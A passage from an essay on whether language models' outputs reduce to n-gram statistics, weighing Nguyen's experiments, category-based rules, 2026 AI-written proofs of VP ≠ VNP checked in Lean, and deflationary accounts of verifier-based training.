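Nguyen doesn't draw the deflationary conclusion, and calls it "intuitively clear" that the best current models go well beyond n-gram rules. This is a judgement rather than a result, because none of Nguyen's experiments involve such a model. It still matters for anyone who cites the 79% as evidence against understanding, because it comes from the person who measured that figure.

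If Nguyen's conjecture about rules over categories of words is right, statistics would still partly explain a language model's predictions. The categories would group words that tend to occur in similar contexts, such as the names of animals in children's stories. Counts for the whole group would then apply even to an animal that never follows "lived a" in the training data.

If this is right, "mere" becomes harder to justify as the categories become more abstract. A rule that expects a noun after an article and an adjective is both a statistical regularity and a rule of English grammar. Using categories such as "the main character" or "a number two less than the last one" would be even closer to what we ordinarily call following a story or subtracting. A deflationist could still call all of these statistics, but that would no longer imply that the model uses only the surface of the text.

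Such an account could also fit any predictions, because with enough categories someone could create a separate one for every context. A ruleset with one rule per token has the same problem, which is why Nguyen asks for a set of rules that is small as well as correct. To test the account fairly, researchers would fix the categories before looking at the model's predictions and count how many the account needed.

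### A proof that the training data did not contain

Results from 2026 test much harder whether a model's outputs could come from counts of short token sequences. On 23 November, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later that day.

The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids have many more terms, but in the permanent they all have a plus sign. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on a research blog, Lance Fortnow explains that this small change makes a big difference. There are efficient ways to compute the determinant with additions and multiplications alone. Anthropic's proof shows that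 for an n × n grid, the permanent needs at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

such operations, where c is a positive constant. Since n^k is 2^(k × log₂ n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, this is more than any polynomial in n.

Both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this certifies them well beyond the usual standard for a journal article.

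These proofs refute the claim that the outputs of today's best models are functions of short n-gram counts. The training data contained no known proof to copy, and each step has to fit definitions and intermediate results from much earlier in the argument. The same seven tokens, such as "so it follows that the rank is", can need different continuations in different proofs. Even a rule that wrote an acceptable token 99% of the time would have almost no chance of writing a long proof. If its errors were independent, the probability of writing 10,000 tokens without an error would be 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

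The claim would still fail if the model made many attempts and a checker discarded the failures. An earlier release illustrates how selective published results can be. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems in October and published results on 372, mostly full solutions. Each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. The successes were selected from a larger number of attempts, but results on about one problem in eleven are far more than a short counting rule could achieve with that many tokens.

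The refutation doesn't extend to Nguyen's own models, which are far smaller and had only next-token training on stories or encyclopedia articles. Current models usually get further training on problems with checkable answers. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a deflationary account of this training, in which a model generates many attempts, an external program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In their words, this amounts to "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters".

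On that account, the verifier is responsible for much of the improvement in answers. But the account also no longer links the model's answers to n-gram counts, because training on verified answers rewards a model for producing what works, even if such text is rare, whereas training on text rewards it for predicting what usually comes next. Kambhampati and colleagues also mention a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence is shifting the testing part of generate-and-test into the generating part. By that standard, the training they describe could produce intelligence.

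Their main argument is about the text a model writes before its answer. When a model writes "aha", they say, its next step differs only in having one more token in the context, so we shouldn't take the word as a sign of sudden insight. They point to studies in which the intermediate text did not lead logically to the answer. A Lean proof is different because the derivation is itself the answer, and every step has to be valid. Such a proof shows that the model can produce a correct argument, but not that the model found the argument by following those steps.

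Proof checkers raise a separate question about how much of the ability belongs to the model. Kambhampati's 2024 paper recommends combining language models with external verifiers and praises the models as generators of ideas, so a proof found this way would not contradict it. Kambhampati does deny that the model can guarantee its own answers. When Anthropic had a team of AI agents write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, Lean checked the finished proof, but a checker can't come up with the argument itself. That work closely followed Andrew Wiles's existing proof, whereas VP ≠ VNP had no earlier proof to follow.

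Aaronson describes another result that makes it harder to credit a proof checker. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, a major open problem for decades. They write that AI generated the main ideas entirely, with minimal intellectual input from people. They then verified and simplified the work themselves.

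These results are strong evidence of mathematical competence, here meaning an ability that extends to new cases. They leave more doubt about how the models work. According to Aaronson, both proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with diagonalization, a long-established technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Human mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques, so a deflationist could not distinguish the models' work from theirs just by saying that the models retrieved known techniques and combined them in a new way.

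A model that can prove such a theorem might still agree with n-gram rules on most tokens of a children's story. It would have few opportunities to use its mathematical ability there, and it would still predict "a" after "Once upon".
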